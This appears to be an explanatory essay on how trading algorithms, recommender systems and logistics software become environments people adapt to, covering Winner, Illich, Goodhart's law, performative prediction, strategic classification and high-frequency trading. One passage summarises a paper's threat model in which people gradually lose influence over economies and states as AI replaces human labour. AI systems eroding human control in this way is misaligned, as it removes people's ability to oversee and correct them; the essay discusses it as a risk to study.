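# When automated systems become environments that people adapt to: trading, recommendation, logistics and the agent economy

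## What is the difference between using a tool and living in an environment?

Trading algorithms, recommender systems and logistics software began as tools. A trading algorithm buys and sells in a financial market. A recommender system picks and ranks what each person sees on a screen. Logistics software plans how goods move and assigns people the next item to move. Each serves somebody's purpose, but all three now also affect many people who never chose them, and many of those people have changed how they invest, write, watch or work as a result.

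The stock market shows the difference. Suppose a fund manager wants to sell two million shares. She uses a program that splits the order into thousands of small pieces and sells them over the day, so that no single sale pushes the price down much. She chose the program and set its selling speed, and if she dislikes what it is doing, she can stop it and telephone a broker. Now suppose a small investor sells two hundred shares of the same company that afternoon without a program of his own. Programs still helped to set the price he gets, and the firm on the other side of his sale very probably uses one to quote its prices. He had no say in what these programs are designed to do, and he cannot switch them off. He can stop investing in shares and give up whatever his savings would have earned there, or he can learn how such a market behaves and trade accordingly, for instance by naming the lowest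 price he will take.

The manager has a tool: she decides when to use it and for what, and she can put it down at little cost. The investor lives in an environment. A system is an environment for a group of people to the extent that four things are true:

1. People who do not use the system still bear its effects.
2. Leaving costs them more than adapting does.
3. They cannot set its goals.
4. Its operators keep adjusting it to behaviour that the system has already changed.

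A recommendation system can adjust to behaviour that it has changed. If an online shop recommends garden chairs, it will sell more of them, and its engineers then feed the sales records into the next version of the software as evidence that customers like garden chairs.

The difference between using a tool and living in an environment is a matter of degree. Someone who buys an index fund at thirty and sells it at sixty-five hardly notices how the market works from minute to minute, while a day trader focuses on little else. A courier with three delivery apps can leave any one of them more easily than a courier with only one. The same software can also be a tool to one person and an environment to another at the same time. The fund manager uses her own program as a tool, but everyone else's programs are part of the market she has to sell in. Schinkel (2023) makes a similar point in *Steps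 to an Ecology of Algorithms*, which treats infrastructure as dependent on the observer. On this view, what supports one person's activity unnoticed may be something another person has to deal with.

An environment in this sense need not be bad, and it is not new. A small investor in 1960 also took a price that others had set, on an exchange whose rules he had no part in writing. Money and language would pass most of the four tests. So showing that software has become an environment doesn't settle much. We still have to find out what people changed because of it, whether the change left them worse off, and whether they could change the software in return.

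### Winner, Illich and the re-engineering of people

Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, worked out one version of this distinction in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He began with the ordinary picture of tool use, in which a person has a purpose, picks a tool, uses it and judges the result against that purpose. Winner thought this hardly ever happens in a society of large technical systems. Most people encounter a telephone network or a power grid only as consumers, and have no part in setting its goals, choosing its design or running it. He called this "utilization" and reserved "use" for people who follow the whole process from purpose to result.

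He then described something that goes further, reverse adaptation, which is "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". One of his examples is the computer-scored American college entrance examinations, which could score only what a student was able to express in pencil-marked squares in four hours. Many pupils in their last year of school spent most of their time practising for this, so the examinations began to determine what pupils learned as well as measure it. People began to worry that elementary writing skills were deteriorating because the examinations did not measure them. An official of the testing organisation reported teachers' warning that schools would not value writing unless the examiners required it.

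Adaptation is a lasting change in what people do, say or learn because of how an automated system behaves or how they expect it to behave. Reverse adaptation is a stronger claim, that what people want changes too. A pupil who drills multiple-choice questions to get into college but still thinks essays matter more has adapted. If she comes to believe that a good education simply is a high score, she has adapted in reverse. Behaviour is fairly easy to observe, but it is much harder to find out what people want, and Winner supported his claim with arguments and illustrations but little measurement. He suggested testing it by working out how much of the federal budget or of consumer spending fits his account and how much fits the ordinary one, but said that doing so was not his purpose.

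Much of the book applies the idea to organisations. Large firms escape the market by buying their suppliers or signing long contracts with them. Industries come to dominate the agencies that regulate them. After putting men on the Moon, NASA looked for another mission. Power companies spent millions advertising luxury appliances while warning the public of an energy crisis, which Winner called double reverse adaptation. He tends to write that "the system" seeks and discovers things, which makes it hard to see which people did what. He did limit his claim, writing that the patterns are not universal and that nobody was saying the car literally drives itself. Nor did he think that the needs companies stir up by advertising are false, since people really do have them. He objected that these needs are not autonomous, because they arise largely from a company's need for customers who feel them.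 Similarly, someone who spends an evening on a video feed may be right that she enjoyed it, but how she came to want it remains an open question.

Winner says less about why people cannot simply walk away. The social critic Ivan Illich explains this better with his idea of radical monopoly, which he described in *Tools for Conviviality* (1973) and in a chapter of *Energy and Equity* (1973). An ordinary monopoly limits the choice of brand. If Coca-Cola is the only soft drink on sale, a thirsty person can still drink water or beer. A monopoly becomes radical when one type of industrial product becomes the only way to meet a pressing need, so that people can no longer meet it by their own efforts.

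Illich's main example is the car. He argued that motor traffic in Los Angeles had practically ruled out getting about on foot or by bicycle, whether people drove Chevrolets or Fords. "Cars create distance," he wrote. Planners build highways through places where people live, homes and shops move further apart, and people then need cars to cover the distance that cars created. This affects residents who have never owned a car as much as anybody, even though no law forbids them to walk.

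Illich also used burial in Mexico to show how such a monopoly gets established. A generation earlier, families had held the wake, the funeral and the dinner themselves, and had needed only a gravedigger and a priest from outside. When funeral homes opened in the big cities, they had trouble finding clients because people still knew how to bury their dead. During the 1960s the homes gained control of new cemeteries and began to sell packages of casket, church service and embalming. By the time Illich was writing, legislators were passing laws that required families to use a mortician. None of these steps required anyone to decide that families should lose the ability to conduct a funeral.

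Illich believed that some tools, such as multilane highways and compulsory school systems, do harm no matter who owns them. Marxists disagree, and Cleaver notes in *Industrialism or Capitalism?* that he and his fellow Marxists criticise capitalism where Illich criticises industrialism. If Illich is right, a recommender system would affect its audience in much the same way under public ownership. A Marxist would look first at who profits from the system and who sets its goals.

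Brett Frischmann and Evan Selinger applied this line of thought to networked software in their book *Re-Engineering Humanity* (2018). Their later chapter, *Why a Commitment to Pluralism Should Limit How Humanity Is Re-Engineered* (2020), builds on the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which can simulate any life a person would like to have. Nozick asked whether you would plug in. Because that choice is about your own life, the machine is still a tool in that respect. Frischmann and Selinger's variant, the Experience Machine n.0, is about people who build a world that others, including later generations, will live in. They ask these builders to leave room for the freedom to be off and for freedom from what they call engineered determinism, in which people have become fully predictable and programmable.

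They suggest comparing people with "simple machines", which are programmed and predictable, and examining people's surroundings if they consistently behave that way. This seems a sensible way to decide where to look, but it cannot do much more, because commuters are extremely predictable and many of them are content with the timetable. Frischmann accepts that the process is not new, and told The Economist that human civilisations have re-engineered humanity for millennia.

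The speed of the adjustment may be new. Illich's highways remade the city, and planners then built more highways for the remade city, but each round took years. A software operator can measure what people did yesterday and change what they encounter today, often without anyone looking at the change. *Smart technologies*, a concept article in the journal Internet Policy Review, adds that such systems use their inferences to anticipate behaviour, so a person's surroundings can change in response to something she has not yet done. Schinkel observes that algorithms also increasingly operate on worlds that other algorithms have already sorted.

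### Is this technological determinism?

Critics have long called accounts like these technological determinism, the view that technology changes by its own logic and society has to follow. In *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology*, Brey lists Winner's 1977 book among the works that presuppose such a view, along with those of Jacques Ellul, a French thinker on whom Winner drew heavily. Brey also reports that several sociologists and historians have charged that the view does not fit the evidence.

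The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Judy Wajcman use the stirrup to explain what is wrong with technological determinism. The historian Lynn White had argued that the stirrup brought about feudalism. In his account, it let a rider strike hard without falling off, but fighting this way required expensive horses, armour and training, which only a society organised around an elite of landed warriors could pay for. MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999), in *Introductory essay*, reply that this may have been true among the Franks, but the stirrup had no such effect in Anglo-Saxon England. Something besides the stirrup must have contributed, such as the decline in trade that left land as the only reliable source of wealth. They also make a practical objection that bears directly on any study of how people adapt, which is that determinism "focuses our minds on how to adapt to technological change" and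 takes the question of how to shape it out of politics.

Illich's own example is open to the same criticism, because American farm families did not just give in to the car. According to Handy-Marchello's 2003 *Review of Consumers in the Country*, a book by the historian Ronald Kline, farm people resisted cars, telephones and electricity until they found them useful enough to justify the expense. The companies and federal agencies promoting these technologies expected them to make farm life urban, but farmers defied that expectation even after buying them. *Users as Agents of Technological Change* (1996), which Kline wrote with Trevor Pinch about the rural car, argues that users themselves help change technology. Elsewhere Kline treats resistance as a common form of negotiation that helps determine a technology's final shape. His cases range from Midwestern labourers who broke farm machines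 in the 1870s to the farmers who kept Daylight Savings Time out of Wisconsin until 1957.

MacKenzie and Wajcman themselves supply half of the reply to all this. "Hard" determinism, the view that a given machine produces a given society, is false, but a "soft" version is still defensible, because a technology can have social effects even if they are complicated and depend on circumstances. For this reason, they begin their collection with an article by Winner, who argues that designers can open some social options and close others, whether or not they intend to. MacKenzie and Wajcman accept the general form of his argument but doubt his forecasts. Winner had feared that nuclear power based on plutonium would erode civil liberties, because states would need more surveillance to prevent theft. By 1999 there was still plenty of uranium, and the modest amount of recycling had led to no such restrictions.

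The other half comes from Winner. As Brey summarises it, Winner's answer to the sociologists was that they study the groups that helped make a technology and overlook those who bear its effects but had no place in the negotiations. Brey thinks this shows that the sociologists' work is narrow in scope but leaves their method mostly intact. That seems fair, but the narrowness matters a great deal here because such a study could miss people like the small investor, the warehouse worker and the viewer.

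The examples of the farmers and the Los Angeles pedestrian conflict less than they seem to, because they come from different stages of the car's adoption. A farm family deciding whether to buy its first car could wait, refuse, or find an unexpected use for it. Someone who moves to a city after two generations have built it around cars has far fewer choices. People made both arrangements and could in principle remake them. Calling a system an environment means only that the people affected by it would find it hard to remake at present, and how hard has to be judged from the evidence in each case.

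### What the three systems do

Trading algorithms decide what to buy or sell, how much, at what price, when, and on which exchange. Their main data are current bids and offers, recent trades and past prices, and some also process news and company reports. Different users have different aims. A pension fund uses an execution algorithm, like the one in the opening example, to complete a large order cheaply. A market-making firm runs programs that continuously offer to buy and sell, and it earns the small difference between the two prices. High-frequency traders react to a price change on one exchange before it shows up on another, in well under a thousandth of a second. The firm that runs each program sets its goal, but the results also affect people who place no orders, such as savers whose pensions are invested in the market.

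A recommender system has a different problem. It must choose perhaps ten items to show from millions of videos, posts or products. Typically one program narrows the millions down to a few hundred candidates, and a second predicts how likely the person is to click, keep watching, buy, comment or share each one. The company gives each response a weight, adds up the weighted predictions and shows the items with the highest totals, usually after applying further rules, such as one against showing five clips from the same source in a row. The predictions are based on what the person did before, what similar people did, and details such as the time of day and the type of phone. Viewers can press "like" or "not interested", but the company chooses the weights with its own revenue in mind. The ranking largely determines whether anyone sees a creator's videos or a seller's products.

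Logistics software consists of several programs. Before anyone orders a kettle, one program forecasts how many kettles a region will want and recommends which warehouse should stock them. When an order arrives, another assigns it to a worker, directs her to the right shelf and records how long she takes. Others plan how to load the vans, set the order of the stops and give the customer a delivery time. On platforms that use freelance couriers, software also offers each job to a particular driver and sets the pay. The data come from orders, stock records, handheld scanners, satellite positioning, traffic reports and customers' ratings. Retailers, carriers and platforms set the targets, mostly for cost and speed. Researchers use the term algorithmic management when such programs assign, time, price or assess people's work, and workers can leave it only by leaving the job.

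Trading, recommendation and logistics are natural test cases for a much larger claim. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well because they needed human labour and thought, and that as AI replaces both, people could gradually lose their influence over all three, without any sudden takeover. The paper mentions these test cases as areas where people have already delegated a small share of economic choices, but does not examine what happened there. Their history can show how much say people keep over a system once they have arranged their lives around it, but it can show much less about a world that has stopped needing people, because all three systems still run on human money, attention and work.

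## How does a system change the behaviour it measures?

Engineers have to adjust software to behaviour that the software has already changed. Economists ran into the same problem with government policy decades earlier, and two of their ideas, Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique, are still the usual starting points for studying it.

### Goodhart, Lucas and the money supply

Around 1970, economists at the Bank of England could use national income, prices and interest rates to predict fairly well how much money people and companies would hold. They hoped this stable relationship would help guide policy. In 1971, the authorities changed how they controlled the banks. They dropped the ceilings on lending, and the big banks gave up the agreements that had fixed their interest rates.

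In the Bank of England research paper *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, Hacche compared the old equations' predictions with what happened over the next ten quarters. The predictions for broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, were too low in nine quarters, and in eight of these the error was more than twice the equation's standard error. Hacche attributed this mainly to banks starting to compete for large deposits, which made it more attractive to hold money that earned interest.

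Charles Goodhart, who had co-written one of the earlier studies, generalised the lesson at a conference in Sydney in 1975, saying that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse" once the authorities try to use it for control. The remark appears in his *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). In a later account, reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls it a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation. He had been struck that in most countries the relationship broke down worst for whichever measure of money the central bank had picked as its target. The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a later rewording by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

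The British figures don't fit Strathern's wording very well, because the banks were competing under new rules, not inflating deposits to hit a target. The equations described how the banks had behaved under the old rules. Their case is closer to the argument the economist Robert Lucas made in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Economists were using large statistical models to compare policies that governments might adopt. Lucas objected that the numbers in these models summarised decisions people had made while expecting a particular policy, and that people would decide differently under another one.

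Lucas's best-known example is the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Governments seemed able to get permanently higher employment by accepting more inflation. In Lucas's model, a producer who sees the price of his goods rise can't tell whether customers want more of them or all prices are rising. He attributes part of the rise to demand and produces more, so past data show inflation and output rising together. But if the government raises inflation permanently, producers come to expect it, and output returns to its earlier level.

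Lucas also calculated how large such a mistake could be. An investment tax credit refunds part of the cost of new equipment, and the leading estimates of its effect treated every credit as permanent. But firms hurry to buy when they expect a credit to end soon. Lucas found that a credit typically absent for five years and then available for one would have about 4.5 times the effect those estimates implied, though he thought a more realistic treatment of delays would reduce the figure somewhat.

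He accepted that the models were good at short-term forecasting, but he didn't think this was evidence that they could predict the effects of a new policy.

### What happens when engineers retrain on the results

The operators of a machine-learning system may refit it to new data every week or every night, so they meet Lucas's problem repeatedly. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave the problem a mathematical form. A prediction is performative if it alters the behaviour it predicts. For example, a bank that thinks a customer may default charges her a higher interest rate, which makes her more likely to default.

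Textbook machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed population. Perdomo and colleagues replace this population with a function, D(θ), which gives the data people generate once the operator uses a model with settings θ. Retraining means repeatedly finding the settings that best fit the data generated under the previous ones and putting the new settings into use.

Suppose a video app queues clips each evening based on a forecast of how many minutes people will watch. With an empty queue, people watch for 10 minutes on average. Each extra minute in the forecast adds clips to the queue, which leads people to watch for half a minute longer. Average viewing in minutes is therefore 10 + 0.5 × the latest forecast.

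The engineers begin with a prediction of 0, and people watch for an average of 10 minutes. After retraining, the prediction is 10 and people watch for 15. The next predictions are 15 and 17.5, and later ones approach 20, where the prediction matches the average viewing time because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. The prediction is 10 minutes below the average in the first round, then 5, then 2.5, and eventually the only remaining error comes from differences between viewers.

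Viewing has doubled. An auditor who compares this month's predictions with this month's viewing will find that they agree, but they would also agree if people had always wanted to watch for 20 minutes, so accuracy can't show whether the system changed how long people watch. Old records help a little because they show the increase, but it might have had another cause. To find out, someone has to change the prediction for some viewers and see whether they watch more or less than the others.

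*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that it is always possible to find predictions that match outcomes on average, even within many different groups, however strongly the predictions influence people. This holds as long as outcomes stay within a bounded range and predictions affect only the outcomes. Someone who saw only the data could therefore easily conclude that the predictor was very good and had no influence.

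Perdomo also proves that such predictions can be useless. Suppose a tutoring company predicts that every pupil has a 50 per cent chance of passing an exam, so it gives them all moderate help, and a random half of them pass. The prediction was right on average, but it didn't identify which pupils would pass. If the company had predicted that everyone would pass and had taught them accordingly, perhaps they all would have passed, making the prediction right for every pupil.

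### When retraining does not settle

The predictions in the video example settled because each extra minute of prediction added less than a minute of viewing. A strong enough response would keep them from settling. Every case in the table starts from a prediction of 0, and only the number that was 0.5 in the video example changes.

| Response to each predicted minute | Successive predictions | Result |
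|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | Settles at 20 |
| 1 | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | Rises by 10 every round |
| 1.2 | 0, 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 | Rises faster every round |
| −1 | 0, 10, 0, 10, 0 | Swings back and forth |

With a response of 1, the prediction is always 10 minutes too low, and each correction raises viewing time by another 10. Real viewers have to sleep, so the climb would eventually stop, but only at the limit of how long people can watch. The last row describes people who do the opposite of what the forecast says, like drivers who avoid a road because an app has predicted a traffic jam there. A prediction of 5 would be exactly right here, but retraining from 0 never reaches it.

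Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their ε is the most the data can shift when the model's settings move by one unit. In the formula that scores the model's errors, γ is the least the formula curves as the settings change, and β limits how quickly its slope can change. If ε is smaller than γ/β, retraining always converges to a single point, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ. For the squared error in the video example, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that the response is below 1. Above the limit, retraining may still converge, but in some cases it never does.

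### Why stable does not mean best

Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining would leave it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower error, with each model judged on the data it would bring about. In the video example, the stable and optimal answers are both 20, but Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show how they can differ.

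The same mathematics applies to shoppers. Suppose that 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another would buy a product if left alone. For every point that a shop's prediction is above or below 50 per cent, the prediction and the advertising based on it raise or lower the actual purchase rate by a quarter of a point. The stable predictions are about 63.3 and 36.7 per cent, because people then buy at those rates. The optimal predictions are 70 and 30 per cent, even though people then buy at rates of 65 and 35 per cent.

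The optimal predictions are five points too extreme, but their average squared error is slightly lower, at 0.230 against 0.232. This is because exaggerating makes people's behaviour less random and so easier to predict. An operator who cares only about accuracy can therefore have a reason to push people further apart.

Optimal here means best by the operator's own measure, which for a company may well be sales or viewing time. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes the need for accuracy from the desire to bring about a particular outcome, and warns that firms with enough influence over people's behaviour can steer them towards whatever is most profitable. However, Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable and optimal points lie close together when people respond weakly, so a company with little influence over its customers gains little by trying to exploit it.

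### Paying to stay where you were

The video example used a formula for people's response without explaining why they behave that way. In research on strategic classification, people respond because they want a favourable decision, and they weigh its value to them against the effort or expense of changing their records. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, identifies this as the main difference from performative prediction, which assumes only that people's responses are smooth.

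*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with studies which found that children do better at school if their parents own many books. A school could use the number of books to choose its pupils, but parents would soon learn of this and fill their attics with unread books. This is gaming, which means changing what a system measures without changing what the measure was meant to stand for. The paper models gaming as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting people, and Contestant, who knows the rule, can alter his record at a cost before Jury applies it. Jury does well if its decisions match the correct ones for people's original records.

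Suppose a lender accepts everyone who scores at least 60, and that people with a true score of 60 or more are good borrowers. Acceptance is worth 1 to each applicant, and each extra point costs 0.1, perhaps in fees for credit cards they don't need, so an applicant will pay for up to ten points. People who score between 50 and 60 therefore raise their scores to 60, and the lender accepts them.

After a while the lender notices that many borrowers with a score of exactly 60 fail to repay, and moves the threshold to 70. People with true scores below 60 would now need more than ten points, so they give up. People with true scores between 60 and 70 used to get the loan without doing anything special, but now they have to pay to raise their scores. Someone with a true score of 65 spends 0.5, and someone at 61 spends 0.9, nearly everything the loan is worth to her.

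The lender again accepts exactly the people with true scores of 60 or more, as it wanted. But the whole burden now falls on these people rather than on those who started the gaming.

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) generalise this result in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*. They define the social burden of a rule as the average cost that people who deserve acceptance would have to incur to get it. They prove that, for a broad class of costs, any threshold that makes the lender more accurate than it would be if it ignored gaming also increases this burden. Among the thresholds worth considering, the most accurate one imposes the largest burden. They suggest that institutions should often choose an intermediate threshold, such as 65 in this example, and accept a few more mistakes.

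The burden can also fall unequally. If each point costs some applicants 0.2, they can gain only five, and those with true scores between 60 and 65 drop out although they are good borrowers. Milli and colleagues examined about 300,000 American credit scores and found that black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. When the researchers raised the threshold, the gap in burden between the two groups grew at every cost per point they assumed.

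A lender might try to avoid this by keeping its rule secret. Hardt and colleagues doubt this would work for long, because information leaks and outsiders can often work out a rule by watching its decisions. They prefer to design rules that account for gaming from the start. On spam from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and their estimate of the spammers' costs was rather inaccurate. But computing the best rule can be extremely hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient method can always find even a rule that is better than slight variations of it.

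### When does a rule make people better?

Milli and colleagues assume that raising a score does not make anyone a better borrower, so all the effort is wasted. This is true if people raise their scores by buying books they never read. But an applicant might also raise her score by paying off her debts, and then the lender would be wrong to treat her as a cheat. How much harm a higher threshold does depends a great deal on which of the two applicants do.

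*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) works out when a rule can get people to do the useful thing. Its main example is a teacher who grades a test and some homework but sees only the marks. A student can study, which improves both marks, or she can cheat on the test and copy the homework from the internet.

Suppose a student can add 3 points to her test mark with an hour of cheating, 3 points to her homework mark with an hour of copying, or 2 points to each with an hour of studying. If only the test counts, she will cheat. But if both count, matching an hour of studying would take her 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying. With suitable weights on the two marks, her best choice is to spend all her time studying, although it is the slower way to improve either one.

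If studying added only 1 point to each mark, she could get the same result by cheating for forty minutes, and no grading rule that rewards higher marks could make studying her best choice. For such a rule to work, the dishonest substitute for an hour of useful effort must take at least an hour. Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove that whenever any rule of this kind can encourage the effort the teacher wants, a simple weighted sum of the marks can too.

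This makes Goodhart's law seem less inevitable. A measure can remain useful as a target if real improvement is the easiest way to score well on it, and adding a second measure that is hard to fake separately may be enough to achieve this. But the teacher has to know how effort turns into marks, and the student has to respond rationally. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) relaxes these assumptions in part by allowing for people who don't fully understand the rule or what causes what.

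A rule can also do harm without anybody gaming it. One risk score for child welfare cases took into account whether a family had used public services. The writer Virginia Eubanks, cited by Kleinberg and Raghavan, argued that families might stop claiming food stamps or public housing for fear of being rated a danger to their children.

### What the models leave out

The 2020 theory assumes that the operator eventually sees how everyone behaved, but a real lender never finds out whether the people it turned away would have repaid. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show that retraining on accepted applicants alone can take a model as far as possible from the stable point, even if nobody reacts to it. In their example, every applicant would repay, but the rule accepts only a tenth of them. Because all of those repay, each round of retraining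 supports the rule, whereas a lender with complete records would end up accepting everybody. They propose assuming the worst, within limits, about the people whose outcomes are missing. In a lending simulation, this did almost as well as having complete records.

In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study a related problem, in which an app's operator learns about all potential users from the existing ones. In the worst case, existing users do what the app predicts while the wider population does the opposite. They also find that the more an operator changes the world, the less it can learn about it.

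People in these models respond individually. They don't coordinate to mislead the system, although *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes the similarity to research on groups of users who do. They also don't compete for a limited number of places, as creators do on a video platform. The survey also raises the concern that the definition of performative prediction is too broad to be of much use. The definition includes voters who change their minds after reading an election forecast, for instance, and many of the situations it covers have simpler, more practical solutions.

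What people want also stays fixed. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model always produces the same behaviour, whenever the operator uses it. In the video example, viewing would therefore drop straight back to 10 minutes if the engineers reset the prediction to 0, but someone who had got into the habit of watching every evening might well carry on. Later researchers have allowed behaviour to depend on what happened before, which can represent a habit but not whether the viewer is glad to have it. In the lending example, acceptance is always worth 1, so Winner's reverse adaptation could never occur.

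The strength of people's response is usually an assumption too. Perdomo and colleagues and Milli and colleagues used real credit data, and Hardt and colleagues used real spam, but all three groups assumed a formula for how people would react. Researchers can only find out whether the true number for a particular group of traders, viewers or drivers is 0.1 or 1.1 by observing those people.

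## How did traders and investors change when algorithms entered the market?

Financial markets are a good place to start studying how people adapt to automated systems, because exchanges record nearly every order and economists can set up small laboratory markets and change one thing at a time.

### The order book

An exchange keeps an order book, a list of the bids and offers that nobody has accepted yet. A trader who places a limit order names a price and waits in the book until someone accepts it. A trader who places a market order accepts the best price already there and trades at once. The book for one company's shares might look like this:

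| Price | Shares on offer | Shares bid for |
|---|---|---|
| $20.03 | 500 | |
| $20.02 | 400 | |
| $20.01 | 300 | |
| $20.00 | | 200 |
| $19.99 | | 600 |
| $19.98 | | 500 |

A small investor can sell 200 shares immediately at $20.00. Someone who sells 1,000 shares with a market order uses up the bids at $20.00 and $19.99 and some of those at $19.98, and gets $19.99 on average. The best bid has dropped by two cents, so everyone watching knows that a larger seller is in the market.

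Market makers place many of the bids and offers in the order book and earn the spread, the gap between the best bid and the best offer, which here is one cent. In *The War Among Algorithms*, an essay on his book *Trading at the Speed of Light* (2021), MacKenzie contrasts their programs with "taking" programs, which accept other people's bids or offers when they calculate that a price is about to move.

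Speed matters to both market makers and takers. Suppose that share-index futures, which are contracts on the future level of the whole stock market, jump in Chicago, and that the company's shares are now worth $20.05. The 300 shares the market maker is offering at $20.01 are now too cheap. If a taker's order reaches the exchange's computers in New Jersey before the market maker can cancel the offer, the taker gains four cents a share, or $12. To make up that loss, the market maker has to buy and resell 1,200 shares at a profit of one cent a share.

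Market makers also race one another, because an exchange fills orders at the same price on a first-come, first-served basis. A buy order at the back of the queue often trades only when so many people are selling that the price is about to fall.

### From the trading floor to the data centre

Before algorithms, people did the trading. On the New York Stock Exchange, a specialist stood on the floor, kept the order book for a few companies and traded with his own firm's money when buyers or sellers were scarce. In Chicago, futures traders shouted and signalled to each other in pits. The sociologist MacKenzie interviewed 337 people for his book, according to a review from the Cato Institute. He says that a trader was still usually a human being around 2001, but by 2021 was very often a specialised chip in one of about two dozen warehouse-like buildings near the big financial centres.

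His explanation is mostly about cost. Human market makers charged high prices, partly because a few of them dominated many markets. Running a cluster of programs costs less than employing dozens of traders. The programs also update their quotes faster when conditions change, so their owners take less risk and can accept a smaller spread.

Regulation mattered too. In 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading, barred other exchanges from trading at a worse price than New York's best quote, but only if traders could accept that quote automatically. Quotes that needed a person on the floor lost their protection. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010), the New York exchange handled about 79 per cent of trading in its listed companies in January 2005, and a small order took about ten seconds. By October 2009, its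 share had fallen to 25 per cent and a small order took 0.7 seconds.

Some floor traders moved into algorithmic trading. In 1999, two former Chicago pit traders founded Jump Trading, now one of the large high-frequency firms. The New York Stock Exchange kept some people on its floor as it automated. In *Blended Automation*, Beunza and Millo (2015) study the exchange's automation between 2003 and 2012. They use the title phrase for a design that introduces programs but preserves the market's social structure.

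The remaining floor traders may still be useful. When the exchange closed its floor in 2020 because of the coronavirus, researchers could compare trading with and without them. Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2023) concluded that floor trading had contributed significantly to the quality of prices, according to *Humans in charge of trading robots* by Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues.

The share of trading done by programs depends on which programs are counted. *How U.S Liquidity is Being Redefined*, by O'Connor (2025) of the broker Liquidnet, attributes close to 45 per cent of American share volume in 2025 to high-frequency traders and non-bank market makers. This figure leaves out the programs that pension funds and other investors use to carry out their own orders. Markets Media's *US equities trading revenues jumped in 2025* puts algorithms and order-routing software at 43 per cent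 of these investors' trading that year. The two percentages can't simply be added, because every trade has two sides and a market maker's program often buys from a pension fund's program. On India's National Stock Exchange, programs account for over half of share volume, but Moneycontrol's *Co-location-based HFTs, global trading firms lead to 4x jump* reports that small investors' adoption of them is still in single digits.

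### How large investors hide their orders

If other traders work out that a fund manager is selling two million shares, they can sell before she has finished and buy back later at the lower price. Large investors responded to this risk by splitting their orders into smaller trades. According to the SEC's release, the average trade in New York-listed shares shrank from 724 shares in January 2005 to 268 in October 2009.

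Investors also sent orders to dark pools, trading venues that don't show orders to anyone before they trade. Many were designed for blocks, traditionally trades of 10,000 shares or more, so that a seller could trade with a single large buyer without alarming other traders. But small trades have since become the norm there too. Using data from the industry regulator FINRA, O'Connor finds that alternative trading systems, the legal category that includes dark pools, now have the smallest average trades in the market. By the middle of 2023, the average had fallen below 100 shares, both at venues run by banks and at others. Liquidnet is known for block trading, so it has some interest in this comparison.

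More than half of American share volume now trades away from the exchanges. Much of this comes from small investors, whose brokers sell their orders to market-making firms. In Europe, most trading still takes place on order books, but the European Union's markets regulator reports that continuous trading on open books declined between 2022 and 2025 (ESMA, 2026).

Splitting a large order into smaller trades does not always hide it. *High-Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders* (van Kervel and Menkveld, 2019) followed the split orders of large institutional investors in Swedish shares. At first, high-frequency traders took the other side, buying while an institution sold, which made its order cheaper to complete. But when the order was among the best informed, they eventually switched to selling alongside the institution. The institutions seemed to take this into account. An investor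 with private information wants to trade quickly before the news gets out, but trading quickly makes her easier to detect.

*High-Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (Korajczyk and Murphy, 2019) examines a Canadian rule change that reduced high-frequency traders' activity. Spreads widened afterwards, which made small trades more expensive, but large institutional trades moved the price less than before, especially when the institutions traded on good information. High-frequency trading therefore seems to make trading cheaper for small investors and more expensive for well-informed fund managers. Small investors may lose some of that gain if those managers run their pensions.

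Investors split their orders, trading firms learn to recognise the pieces, and investors then vary the size, timing and venue to make the pieces harder to recognise. This kind of feedback loop makes a system an environment. Fund managers have also handed more of the work to software. According to Coalition Greenwich, a research firm, 36 per cent of investors' trading desks now use an "algo wheel", software that distributes orders among brokers' algorithms.

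### The speed race

Fund managers tried to make their trading harder to detect, while trading firms tried to trade faster. In 2010 Spread Networks finished a fibre-optic cable between Chicago and the New York area that cost about $300 million and cut a signal's round trip from 16 to 13 milliseconds. Microwave links soon made it obsolete for the fastest traders, because radio waves travel faster through air than light does through glass. MacKenzie reports that the fastest microwave links between the two cities now differ by no more than a millionth of a second. One engineer told him that the makers of trading chips regularly release updates that each save five to ten billionths of a second, and called it mind-numbing that so many highly trained people spend their days and nights on this.

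In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) found that competition among traders had not eliminated an easy profit, although it usually does. The profit came from gaps between the price of share-index futures in Chicago and the price of a New York fund that tracks the same index. The typical gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 in 2011, but the profit from it hardly changed, so faster equipment affected who earned the profit rather than how much there was. They blame the design of the market, because when an exchange handles orders one at a time, one trader's order is always handled before another's.

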